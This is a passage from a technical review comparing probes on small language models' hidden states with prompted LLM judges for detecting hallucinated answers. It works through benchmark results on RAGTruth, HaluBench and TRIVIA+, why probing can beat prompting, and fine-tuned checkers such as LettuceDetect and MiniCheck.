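Suppose the Jeep answer breaks into five statements and the manual supports all of them except the one about "Hey Chrysler". Faithfulness is then 4/5, or 0.8, and the hallucination score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The score is graded even though each verdict is a yes or a no, but it depends on the number of statements in the answer. One unsupported statement gives a score of 0.05 in an answer with 20 statements and 0.5 in an answer with two, while the usual labels count both answers as hallucinated.

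The AUROCs below average the extractor results over Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Detector | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o inside RAGAS | 0.821 | 0.816 | 0.839 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| Best extractor recipe on each set | 0.697 | 0.817 | 0.804 |
| One extractor recipe throughout | 0.697 | 0.817 | 0.768 |

The best extractor recipe beat the plain prompt on all three datasets. It tied with RAGAS on ExpertQA (a difference of 0.0005), but lost to it by 0.035 on RAGTruth and by 0.124 on EManual. The abstract describes the extractors as comparable to strong proprietary baselines. That is fair for ExpertQA and arguable for RAGTruth, but not fair for EManual.

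The third row slightly overstates the extractors' performance because it reports the best of 16 recipes for each dataset, chosen after seeing the test results. The last row avoids this by using the same recipe, lookback ratios reduced by PCA and classified by TabPFN, on every dataset. That recipe still beat the plain prompt on all of them. Of the 48 pairings of recipe and dataset, 39 beat the plain prompt, but only one scored higher than RAGAS, on ExpertQA, where the two were effectively tied.

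How the researchers prompted GPT-4o affected AUROC at least as much as whether they used GPT-4o or a small extractor. Switching GPT-4o from the plain prompt to RAGAS raised its AUROC by 0.074 to 0.198, while the extractors beat the plain prompt by 0.074 to 0.104. The extractors therefore outperformed GPT-4o with the plain prompt, but mostly did not outperform it with RAGAS.

### How a verdict becomes a score

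The plain-prompt figures have another problem. AUROC needs a score for each answer, but Belikova and colleagues do not explain in their paper or conference poster how they turned GPT-4o's replies into scores. They may have used the probability GPT-4o gave to the word "yes", asked it for a number, or counted its verdict as 0 or 1.

If they counted verdicts as 0 or 1, the AUROC is just the balanced accuracy and understates how well GPT-4o could have ranked the answers. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose GPT-4o has some underlying level of suspicion about each answer, which follows a bell curve for hallucinated answers and another of equal width for supported ones. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. If the cut-off for a "hallucinated" verdict lies halfway between them, then

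balanced accuracy = Φ(*d*/2) and AUROC of the graded scores = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. On RAGTruth, a balanced accuracy of 0.700 gives *d* = 1.05 and a graded AUROC of 0.77. The same steps give 0.67 on EManual and 0.82 on ExpertQA. A cut-off anywhere else would make the implied AUROCs higher still.

On these assumptions, the extractors' lead over the plain prompt shrinks to about 0.03 on EManual and RAGTruth and disappears on ExpertQA. If the researchers already used a graded score, the full lead remains. The comparison with RAGAS is unaffected either way, because RAGAS returns a graded score by design.

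More training data might have helped the extractors against RAGAS. Volodichev and colleagues trained on 3,921 labelled answers and reached AUROCs of up to 0.880 on RAGTruth questions. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers from all three RAGTruth tasks and reached 0.858 to 0.870. Both results are above the 0.839 that GPT-4o scored inside RAGAS, but the test answers may differ. Belikova and colleagues' poster names only GPT-3.5-turbo as the generator, while the other two groups pooled answers from all six RAGTruth generators. Mixing weak and strong generators can make ranking easier, because a detector can raise its AUROC just by recognising which kind of generator wrote the answer. More training data might close the gap on RAGTruth, but these results don't establish that, and they provide no evidence about the much larger gap on EManual.

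### Nine open judges

In October 2026, Volodichev and colleagues compared their Qwen3 extractors with nine open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, which they prompted as judges. The experiment doesn't include large judges, but it is more carefully controlled than the one with GPT-4o and shows how quickly judges have improved.

Each judge received the source, question and answer in one of four prompt templates, including one with eight solved examples. The researchers switched off any reasoning mode and allowed a single token of output, either "True" for hallucinated or "False" for supported. They used the probability of "True" as the judge's score, which was therefore graded like the extractors' scores. They chose each judge's template using the training data and its F1 threshold using the validation data. The extractors benefited much more from the labels, since their classifiers were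 trained on 2,263 to 4,206 answers from the same benchmark.

The table gives AUROC first and F1 second. Both extractors in it use hidden states together with sink scores from every head.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 0.909 / 0.623 | 0.859 / 0.755 | 0.786 / 0.655 |
| Gemma-4-E4B as judge | 0.878 / 0.617 | 0.855 / 0.751 | 0.774 / 0.621 |
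| Granite-4.2-8B as judge | 0.843 / 0.547 | 0.848 / 0.753 | 0.755 / 0.645 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.688 / 0.363 | 0.754 / 0.684 | 0.688 / 0.564 |
| Qwen3-4B as extractor | 0.875 / 0.566 | 0.877 / 0.776 | 0.820 / 0.674 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as extractor | 0.866 / 0.601 | 0.814 / 0.724 | 0.796 / 0.636 |

Qwen3.5-9B was the strongest judge on all three sets by both measures. On HaluBench and TRIVIA+, the 4-billion-parameter extractor beat it by both measures with less than half as many parameters. On RAGTruth, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the answers better than every extractor tested, with an AUROC of 0.909 against at most 0.880.

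The F1 results on RAGTruth are less clear. The highest score, 0.637, came from the smallest extractor, Qwen3-0.6B, with hidden states and seven attention features. That is above the judge's 0.623, but it is the best of 36 combinations of extractor size and features. The test set had only 160 hallucinated answers, drawn from 150 questions, and F1 varied considerably between extractors with almost the same AUROC. Volodichev and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences between extractors and judges. The AUROC result on RAGTruth, where the judge did better, therefore deserves more weight than the F1 result.

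Grouping the nine judges by the year of the documentation that the researchers cite for each shows a large improvement at roughly constant size. These are average AUROCs:

| Year | Judges | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B, Command-R7B | 0.638 | 0.704 | 0.665 |
| 2025 | Falcon-H1-7B, Phi-4-mini | 0.651 | 0.803 | 0.706 |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B, Granite-4.2-8B, Ministral-3-8B | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.763 |

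The models come from different companies and differ in more than age, so the averages are only a rough guide. Still, an extractor that easily beat the judges of 2024 would have to compete with much stronger judges two years later. On RAGTruth, the 4-billion-parameter extractor scores 0.187 higher than Llama-3.1-8B but 0.034 lower than Qwen3.5-9B. Extractors may improve too. The Qwen3 models date from 2025, and the researchers did not try Qwen3.5-9B as an extractor.

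Limiting the judge to one output token also affects the comparison. It puts the two methods on nearly equal terms, with about one forward pass each, but few people would use a strong judge this way if accuracy were their main concern. A judge that first lists the claims in an answer and checks each one against the source has more chances to catch a small fabrication. GPT-4o's gains with RAGAS are some evidence for this, but RAGAS changed both the procedure and the type of score, so the extra steps may not account for all of the gain.

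More elaborate prompting doesn't always help, however. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a proprietary model from 2024, as a judge on TRIVIA+. With a prompt they had refined by hand, it reached an F1 of 0.694. Adding three examples it had got wrong left F1 almost unchanged at 0.692, and running the prompt through Anthropic's optimisation tool lowered it to 0.670.

That first figure is also higher than the best extractor result on TRIVIA+, 0.674 in the table above. Volodichev and colleagues used the benchmark's original test split, so the two groups appear to have scored the same answers. On RAGTruth questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.617, slightly below the best extractor's 0.637, but Volodichev and colleagues had removed some low-quality answers from that set. Both differences are too small to show which approach is better. The two results suggest that a well-prompted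 proprietary judge from 2024 was already about as good at this task as the extractors of 2026, without any training on the benchmark.

### Judges from 2026

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on Qwen3-4B with a newer proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini. SIRIN is a toolkit that runs several kinds of hallucination detector through one interface. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4-mini without examples and used the probability it gave to the "hallucinated" label as its score, which removes the doubt about the plain GPT-4o figures.

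On RAGTruth, the probes scored answers written by other models. In the data-to-text task, those models had to describe structured data, such as a restaurant's listing, in prose. The table again shows AUROC, then F1.

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe with learned token weights | 0.869 / 0.606 | 0.828 / 0.572 | 0.853 / 0.836 |
| Qwen3-4B, CatBoost on mean hidden states | 0.879 / 0.562 | 0.765 / 0.485 | 0.853 / 0.850 |
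| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.888 / 0.600 | 0.820 / 0.573 | 0.868 / 0.862 |

The probe with learned token weights was within 0.02 of GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC on all three tasks, slightly ahead on summaries and slightly behind on the other two. Parchiev and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, and differences this small could easily be noise. CatBoost was a little closer on questions but clearly worse on summaries. The fairest reading is that a trained 4-billion-parameter extractor and an untrained GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well. (Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B as a judge beat both, at 0.918 to 0.935.)

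GPT-5.4-mini outperformed the best probe on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set that includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, with an AUROC of 0.846 versus 0.784. The probe scored lower even though it used the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, the model that wrote the answers, rather than those of a separate extractor. This is usually considered an advantage because the states come from the process that produced the error.

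The best probe and GPT-5.4-mini were almost level by F1 at marking the exact characters that were hallucinated, but the probe was much better by AUROC. On the English part of PsiloQA, a collection with marked spans, the probe had an F1 of 0.732 and an AUROC of 0.760, while GPT-5.4-mini had 0.724 and 0.638. Most of the AUROC gap probably comes from the form of the output. The probe gave each stretch of text a graded score, while GPT-5.4-mini tagged the parts it classified as hallucinated. Those tags give only a yes or no for each character, which is all that F1 needs.

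Parchiev and colleagues also tested both detectors in systems that answer questions from a long record of past conversations. Each detector scored the answers for support, and the system withheld the worst-scoring fifth. A useful detector should raise the share of correct answers among those that remain.

| Memory system | No detector | Probe | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 62.4% | 71.7% | 68.8% |
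| Mem0 | 37.8% | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| LightMem | 50.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |

The probe did better with SimpleMem, and the judge did better with the other two systems. With LightMem, the probe did not improve accuracy, but it reduced the share of unsupported answers among those that remained from 33.1% to 26.1%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Sonnet 5 classified the answers as supported or unsupported. Fewer unsupported answers need not mean more correct ones, because an answer can be faithful to an incomplete record. These probes take their features from the generator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about small extractors.

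GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5.4, and scoring it by one label's probability prevents it from writing out its reasoning before the verdict. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes larger judges from the same year, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 does much better there than Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models that Belikova and colleagues used as extractors. But Gemma-2-9B was prompted as a judge in that comparison, and prompting a small model often extracts much less information from it than probing does.

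The missing test matters because the available evidence favours the judge. Newer judges outperform older ones of similar size, checking answers statement by statement greatly improved GPT-4o's results, and GPT-5.4-mini already performs about as well as trained probes on RAGTruth while giving only one verdict per answer. A full-size model that reasons before giving its verdict would probably do better, though by how much is unknown. The human labels are imperfect, so there may be little room to improve on the best current scores.

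Anyone choosing between the two methods now can run the missing comparison on their own data. Training a probe already requires a few hundred labelled answers, and some of them can be used to test a current judge. The judge should give a graded score, or both methods should be compared by their final verdicts, because otherwise the choice of measure could decide the result.

### Answers with no source text

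In all of these tests except part of the memory experiment, the prompt contained the evidence needed to check an answer. Without a source, a detector has to rely on what its model learned in training. To reject "Hey Chrysler" without the manual, a judge would need to have learned which commands the car accepts. A probe is limited in the same way, because the small model's hidden states can only reflect what that model learned. Large models generally store more facts, so a large judge should have a bigger advantage without a source than when comparing two texts.

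Older results fit this expectation. In *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models to check answers to 100 Chinese general-knowledge questions from WebQA. GPT-4 judged 82% correctly, compared with 51% for Baichuan2-Chat 7B and 54% for the 13B version. GPT-4's accuracy overstates how well it did, because most of the answers were correct and it missed many of the incorrect ones. Its F1 was only 0.357. All three models are now far out of date, so these percentages don't describe current models, but the reason for the gap still applies.

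Cheng and colleagues also narrowed the gap by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,017 worked examples from GPT-4 and giving it tools, including a web search, a calculator and a program that runs code. In the examples, GPT-4 split an answer into sentences, chose a tool to check each one, and then reviewed the results. The small model's accuracy on WebQA rose from 51% to 80% with this training and these tools. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82% to 91% with the same tools.

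For factual questions, the web search supplies the missing source, so the small model only has to compare the answer with the search results, not recall the fact itself. Extractors handle this kind of comparison well. Cheng and colleagues used prompts and fine-tuning rather than probes, but a natural next step would be to fetch documents first and then run an extractor on them. If the search misses the right page, though, an accurate answer will look unsupported.

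In *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a detector receives a correct reference answer and an edited version with one invented detail, and has to name the type of error. This tests careful comparison in four languages rather than knowledge, since a model could do well without knowing any of the facts involved.

More recent work on source-free checking has focused on mathematics and science problems, where a model can work out whether an answer is right instead of relying on memory. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on small models to predict scores for several aspects of an answer's quality. On the problem sets GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, the probes did far better than prompting the small models and came close to full-size LLM judges.

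*Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares a probe with a judge's own probability of "yes" on reasoning problems, again including MATH. Across three models and two datasets, the probe had the higher AUROC in five of six cases, by 0.030 to 0.169. The size of this advantage depended on the judge's strength. The practical gain was smaller than a reader might expect from those figures. When both methods could send the same number of answers for review, the share of wrong answers among those not sent was 0.38 to 2.01 percentage points lower with the probe.

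These results make it plausible that a small model's hidden states can help check reasoning without a source, but they do not show that a small model can make up for facts it never learned. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, come closer to that question because they want to detect hallucinations on local machines that cannot search the web. They trained classifiers to find the token where a hallucination begins, and found that the hidden states of a smaller model reading the answer can match or beat the generator's own. But they did not compare the classifiers with an LLM judge, and the exact starting point remained difficult to find. On answers from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 54% of the starting points their most precise classifier marked were correct, and it found only 23% of all the actual starting points.

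## Why can reading a small model's states beat asking it?

A small model can judge answers badly when prompted, even when a probe on its hidden states judges them well. Measuring this gap requires keeping the model fixed and changing only how the verdict is obtained.

### Asking and reading the same model

Rathmayr and colleagues compared prompting with probing on the four models behind the Grounding Probe. For prompting, they asked each model whether any part of the response lacked support in the source, and used the probability of "Yes" as the hallucination score. Both methods took one forward pass at the same numerical precision. On the RAGTruth test set, the prompted models had AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, while the probes had 0.879 to 0.894. The smallest gap for any one model was 0.166.

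Prompted Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.661, which is no better than ranking the answers by length (0.664). Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance at 0.418, and reversing its ranking would only raise that to 0.582. But Rathmayr and colleagues used one prompt with no solved examples and did not adapt it to any model. They describe the prompted results as a lower bound, so better prompts might narrow the gap considerably.

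Volodichev and colleagues gave prompting a better chance by trying their four templates on each Qwen3 extractor and keeping the one with the best AUROC on validation data. For the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, this was the template with eight solved examples. The table gives the AUROC of a probe on each model's hidden states alone, then the AUROC of the same model when prompted.

| Qwen3 model | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
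|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.864 / 0.469 | 0.792 / 0.473 | 0.775 / 0.495 |
| 1.7B | 0.855 / 0.443 | 0.824 / 0.510 | 0.786 / 0.433 |
| 4B | 0.869 / 0.769 | 0.846 / 0.799 | 0.807 / 0.753 |
| 8B | 0.862 / 0.814 | 0.846 / 0.835 | 0.804 / 0.752 |

The probe's AUROC is much higher than the prompt's for the two smallest models, whose prompted verdicts are close to chance or below it. At 8 billion parameters, the gap is only 0.011 to 0.052. Adding sink scores to the probe widens the gap to between 0.046 and 0.072 across the three datasets. On RAGTruth, the probe then reaches 0.874, against 0.814 for the prompt.

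The gap between the probe and the prompted verdicts narrows with model size almost entirely because the verdicts improve. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the verdicts' AUROC rises by between 0.257 and 0.362, while the probe's rises by at most 0.054. An explanation has to cover both why the smallest models' verdicts are useless and why a modest gap remains at 8 billion.

### Does judging take less capacity than writing?

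Li and colleagues propose that judging a text accurately takes much less capacity than producing one, which they call the Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis. Writing requires planning and keeping track of long-range dependencies, while judging mostly means spotting inconsistencies and errors. The middle layers of a small model may already contain the information needed to spot them. If so, the model's states could support a good assessment even if the model is too weak to write one.

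They tested the idea with a system called INSPECTOR, which works in four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).
2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scores each solution from 1 to 5 on semantic consistency, logicality, informativeness, fluency and factuality.
3. A small model reads the same scoring prompt. Software pools its hidden states at each layer, reduces them to 50 components and adds a few summary statistics.
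4. A simple classifier learns to predict DeepSeek-V3's score from the most informative layers, using at most five.

The researchers discarded solutions until all five scores were equally common. The classifier then predicted either the exact score or whether it was at least 4. When predicting the exact score, probes reached an F1 of 36 to 65 out of 100, depending on the model, problem set and aspect. The table shows results for predicting whether the score was at least 4, the simpler test, averaged over the 15 combinations of problem set and aspect.

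| Small model | F1 when prompted | F1 when probed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 78.3 |

This F1 averages the F1 for good solutions and the F1 for poor ones, weighted by how common each is. Two of the five scores count as good, so a classifier that called every solution poor would get about 45. Prompting the three smallest models did not do much better than that. Probing worked about equally well at every size, as expected under the hypothesis.

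However, INSPECTOR measures how well a probe imitates a judge. Li and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3's scores as the correct labels, so a probe that reproduced DeepSeek-V3's mistakes would be marked correct. The results show that a small model's hidden states help predict DeepSeek-V3's scores, but they don't show that either model is right. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one rating model could introduce bias.

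The test sets were also very small, with between 17 and 142 solutions each after balancing. The highest F1 in the study, 96.3 for fluency on MATH, comes from a test set of 27 solutions, only one of which was misclassified.

Qwen3-1.7B's probes transferred poorly between problem sets. When the researchers trained them on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, or the reverse, F1 on the simpler task ranged from 24 to 63, compared with 72 to 93 when training and testing used the same problem set. The researchers nevertheless describe the results as comparable. Six of the ten transfer results were no better than calling every solution poor. If the probes had relied on a general ability to evaluate reasoning, they should have transferred from one kind of mathematics problem to another.

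One experiment evaluated the probes on more than their agreement with the judge. Li and colleagues used probes on Qwen3-1.7B to select training examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trained model performed about as well as one trained on examples selected by DeepSeek-V3, and both did better than a model trained on randomly chosen examples. Probes that imitate a judge can therefore be useful in practice, regardless of what they show about the small model's capacity.

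A more basic limitation is that the hypothesis does not explain why a small model's one-word verdict is so much worse than its hidden states, though it may help explain why the model is good enough to serve as an extractor. INSPECTOR's prompted models could write up to 256 tokens, each chosen with some randomness, so poor writing may have hurt their scores. But Rathmayr et al. and Volodichev et al. needed only the probability of one word, which involves no planning or long-range structure, and the smallest models still failed.

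### A good ranking behind a bad threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) propose that the information needed to answer correctly usually reaches the model's output and is lost only when the model turns it into a word. They gave Qwen3-0.6B lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Each of 600 arguments appeared twice, once with its true conclusion and once with that conclusion changed by a single edit so that it no longer followed. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

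A language model computes a score for every possible next token before it outputs one. The *margin* is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and a model restricted to those two tokens outputs YES whenever the margin is positive. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model outputs YES for all four, but the valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so raising the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would make every verdict correct.

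The real margins showed a similar but less tidy pattern. All 1,200 were positive, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but valid conclusions still tended to have larger margins than invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, and it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

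Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while the AUROC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have mainly corrected the model's bias towards YES, and only slightly improved its ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

A probe on the hidden states still beat the margin, with an AUROC of 0.964. But its advantage shrank from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. They also propose using the two AUROCs to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative:

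| Diagnosis | Margin's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a different threshold |
| Concealment | near 0.5 | high | reading the hidden states |
| Absence | low | about equally low | neither |

### What a threshold cannot explain

A bad threshold cannot explain the gaps in AUROC at the start of this section, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Both studies used graded scores from the prompted models, so a general bias towards one answer, which adds the same amount to every score, did not lower their AUROC.

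Qwen2.5 3B showed such a bias, almost never answering "Yes" to Rathmayr and colleagues' prompt, so its F1 was only 0.239 at a threshold of 0.5. A better threshold could raise the F1 but would not change the AUROC of 0.661. Volodichev and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states still had a higher F1 than prompting the model on RAGTruth (0.557 against 0.521) and TRIVIA+ (0.670 against 0.638). The two methods tied on HaluBench at 0.742.

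However, a bias that varies between kinds of text can change how a model ranks responses. For example, if a model gave summaries higher hallucination scores than answers to questions, whether or not they contained hallucinations, mixing the two would lower its AUROC. This doesn't seem to be the main problem for Qwen2.5 3B, because its AUROC on data-to-text answers alone was 0.421, lower than on the three tasks mixed together.

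Qwen3-0.6B meets Villuri and colleagues' criteria for concealment in Volodichev and colleagues' tests, where prompting ranked answers at chance and the probe did better. Yet the same model's margin did well on the logic problems. The two results are directly comparable because Volodichev and colleagues allowed only two possible words, which makes their score rank answers exactly as a margin would. The difference must therefore come from the task or the prompt.

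The logic task may be easier. In 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions, the edit reversed a statement's polarity, such as by adding or removing a "not". Villuri and colleagues also tried a task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model has to check its final position. On short paths, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, a wider gap than on the logic problems. On longer paths, both were close to chance. The researchers tested only synthetic tasks and say the pattern may not hold on natural ones.

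The wording of the question may matter too. Both hallucination studies gave small models a negative question, where "Yes" or "True" meant that the answer was *not* supported. When Villuri and colleagues negated their logic question, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell to 38%. It answered NO only 40 times, and 32 of those were for invalid conclusions, for which the correct answer was now YES. A model that partly ignores the negation would rank answers backwards, which could help explain AUROCs slightly below 0.5. An easy test would be to ask whether the source *supports* the answer and then reverse the score.

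Arbitrary labels can cause a more complete reversal. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to answer with the letters A and B instead of words, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model had separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Reversing the score can correct this, but changing the threshold cannot.

The threshold account matters more when researchers compare final verdicts. INSPECTOR computed the prompted models' F1 from the scores they wrote. A small model that gave almost every solution a 5 would have a poor F1 even if its underlying preferences ranked the solutions well. Some of INSPECTOR's large gap could be a threshold problem, but F1 alone cannot show how much.

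### Fixed weights and learned weights

A prompted margin and a linear probe are closely related, because each is a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state:

margin = *u* · *h*(last layer, last token)

probe score = *w* · *h*(chosen layer, averaged over the answer) + *b*

The weights *u* are the difference between the model's output weights for the two answer words, so they are fixed before the question is asked, whereas the probe's weights *w* are fitted to labelled answers. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) for supported answers and (2, 3) for hallucinated ones. If *u* is (1, 0), the margin between the two answer words is 2 in both cases, so asking the model doesn't distinguish them. A probe with *w* = (0, 1) scores supported answers 1 and hallucinated ones 3, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

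A probe's performance also depends on which layer and tokens it reads. The Grounding Probe did better with a middle layer than with the last one, and better with the whole answer than with one token, whereas a prompted verdict comes from the last layer at a single token. The comparison is imperfect because that token follows an explicit question about support, so the model may have gathered relevant information there.

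Labelled training data is probably at least as important. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with prompted answers in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three question sets, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the advantage to better calibration, and noted that the result is unsurprising when probes train on many labelled examples and the prompted model sees none.

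The Grounding Probe results support this explanation. The probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on answer correctness, without source texts, scored 0.642 with Qwen2.5 3B and 0.662 with Qwen2.5 14B on RAGTruth. Prompting the same two models scored higher, at 0.661 and 0.728. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, with 0.706 for the probe and 0.418 for the prompt, though these probes also differed in layer and precision. Still, on the Qwen models, access to the hidden states was not enough to beat a simple prompt, because the probes also needed labels for the right task.

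Prompting and probing can also capture different information. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, with weights chosen on 500 validation examples, and it was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, prompting was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. Anyone with a trained probe could therefore try adding the same model's prompted score as another feature, though this takes some extra computation.

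### How much do hidden states add?

A probe can also score well by picking up information that is available without hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested for this by building the best detector they could from other information, then adding hidden states and measuring the gain.

The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, a model had to name the catalogue identifier for an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and they counted an answer as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other was multiple choice. The baseline detector combined the answer's text and format, the prompt, the model's token probabilities, and its consistency when asked repeatedly. The table gives AUROCs.

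| Task and generator | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The baseline in the last row used only the text of the option Llama had selected, though Llama often explained its choice as well. When the researchers added the full response to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, which the paper's abstract gives as about 0.039. The abstract's other figure, about 0.004, is the gain on the identifier task.

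On the identifier task, hidden states predict errors well on their own but add almost nothing to the visible output. The identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.9826, which left little room for improvement. On multiple choice, hidden states alone beat the full baseline in the table for both models. The gain from hidden states therefore depends heavily on how well the visible output already predicts errors.

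Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of checking them. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted Qwen3-4B's errors better than hidden states did, with an AUROC of 0.947 compared with 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to detect without a probe.

None of these results concerns contextual hallucination, and in the cybersecurity tests the hidden states came from the generator itself. An organisation checking a proprietary model's finished answer would also lack some of the baseline features. It may not have the generator's token probabilities, and it would have to pay for repeated answers to measure consistency.

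Volodichev and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as a separate extractor and found that adding hidden states to nine output-probability features raised AUROC by 0.102 on RAGTruth questions, 0.171 on HaluBench and 0.101 on TRIVIA+. When the baseline also included seven attention features, the gain fell to 0.016 on RAGTruth but was still 0.158 on HaluBench and 0.106 on TRIVIA+. Hidden states thus add a great deal to output probabilities, though on RAGTruth a few attention features can supply most of the same information.

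Visible features of the text explain only part of these scores. On HaluBench and TRIVIA+, every feature set that included hidden states beat a classifier using only the answer's words by more than 0.1. On RAGTruth, when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC of their best probe fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

Hidden states may help more in judging whether a source supports an answer than in judging whether the answer is factually correct, because the extractor has both the source and the answer in its input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. In that paper, hidden states improved predictions of whether a model's answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

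A probe could still gain from recognising difficult questions, on which all generators tend to hallucinate more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this for a model's own reasoning. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. RAGTruth is well suited to the same test because it contains answers from six generators to every prompt. Comparing only answers to the same prompt would remove the effect of difficulty and show how well an extractor recognises unsupported answers.

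## Is it better to fine-tune the small model?

Fine-tuning changes the small model's weights, while a probe leaves them unchanged. When Parchiev and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuned model's AUROC was at least 0.039 higher than the better probe's on each of the three RAGTruth tasks.

Other comparisons are closer, because ready-made checkers differ from extractors in size, training data and the kind of input they take. Some of these checkers have outscored large proprietary models used as judges, but several of those results depend on how researchers prompted the judge.

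### Three kinds of checker

*LettuceDetect* fine-tunes ModernBERT, an *encoder* with 150 or 396 million parameters, to label every token of an answer as supported or hallucinated. An encoder reads a whole text and generates none, and unlike in the extractors described so far, each token can also draw on the ones after it. In one RAGTruth example, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, according to the source, but the answer has "highest 75%". The annotators marked those words, so their tokens get the label 1 and the rest of that sentence gets 0.

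The trained encoder gives each answer token a probability, and software joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted span. Rathmayr and colleagues use the highest token probability as the score for the whole answer. A short invented command can therefore determine the score of a long answer, whereas it has less effect on the Grounding Probe's average.

MiniCheck and HHEM instead estimate the probability that a source supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiniCheck-7B was trained on 14,000 examples from ANLI, a collection of text pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, and 21,000 synthetic examples from Llama 3.1 405B. If a source is long, MiniCheck splits it into chunks, scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score. This works well when one passage is enough to judge the claim, but a claim that combines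 facts from two chunks may look unsupported in both.

Lynx, HalluGuard and FaithLens write out reasoning or an explanation along with the verdict. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this in four steps:

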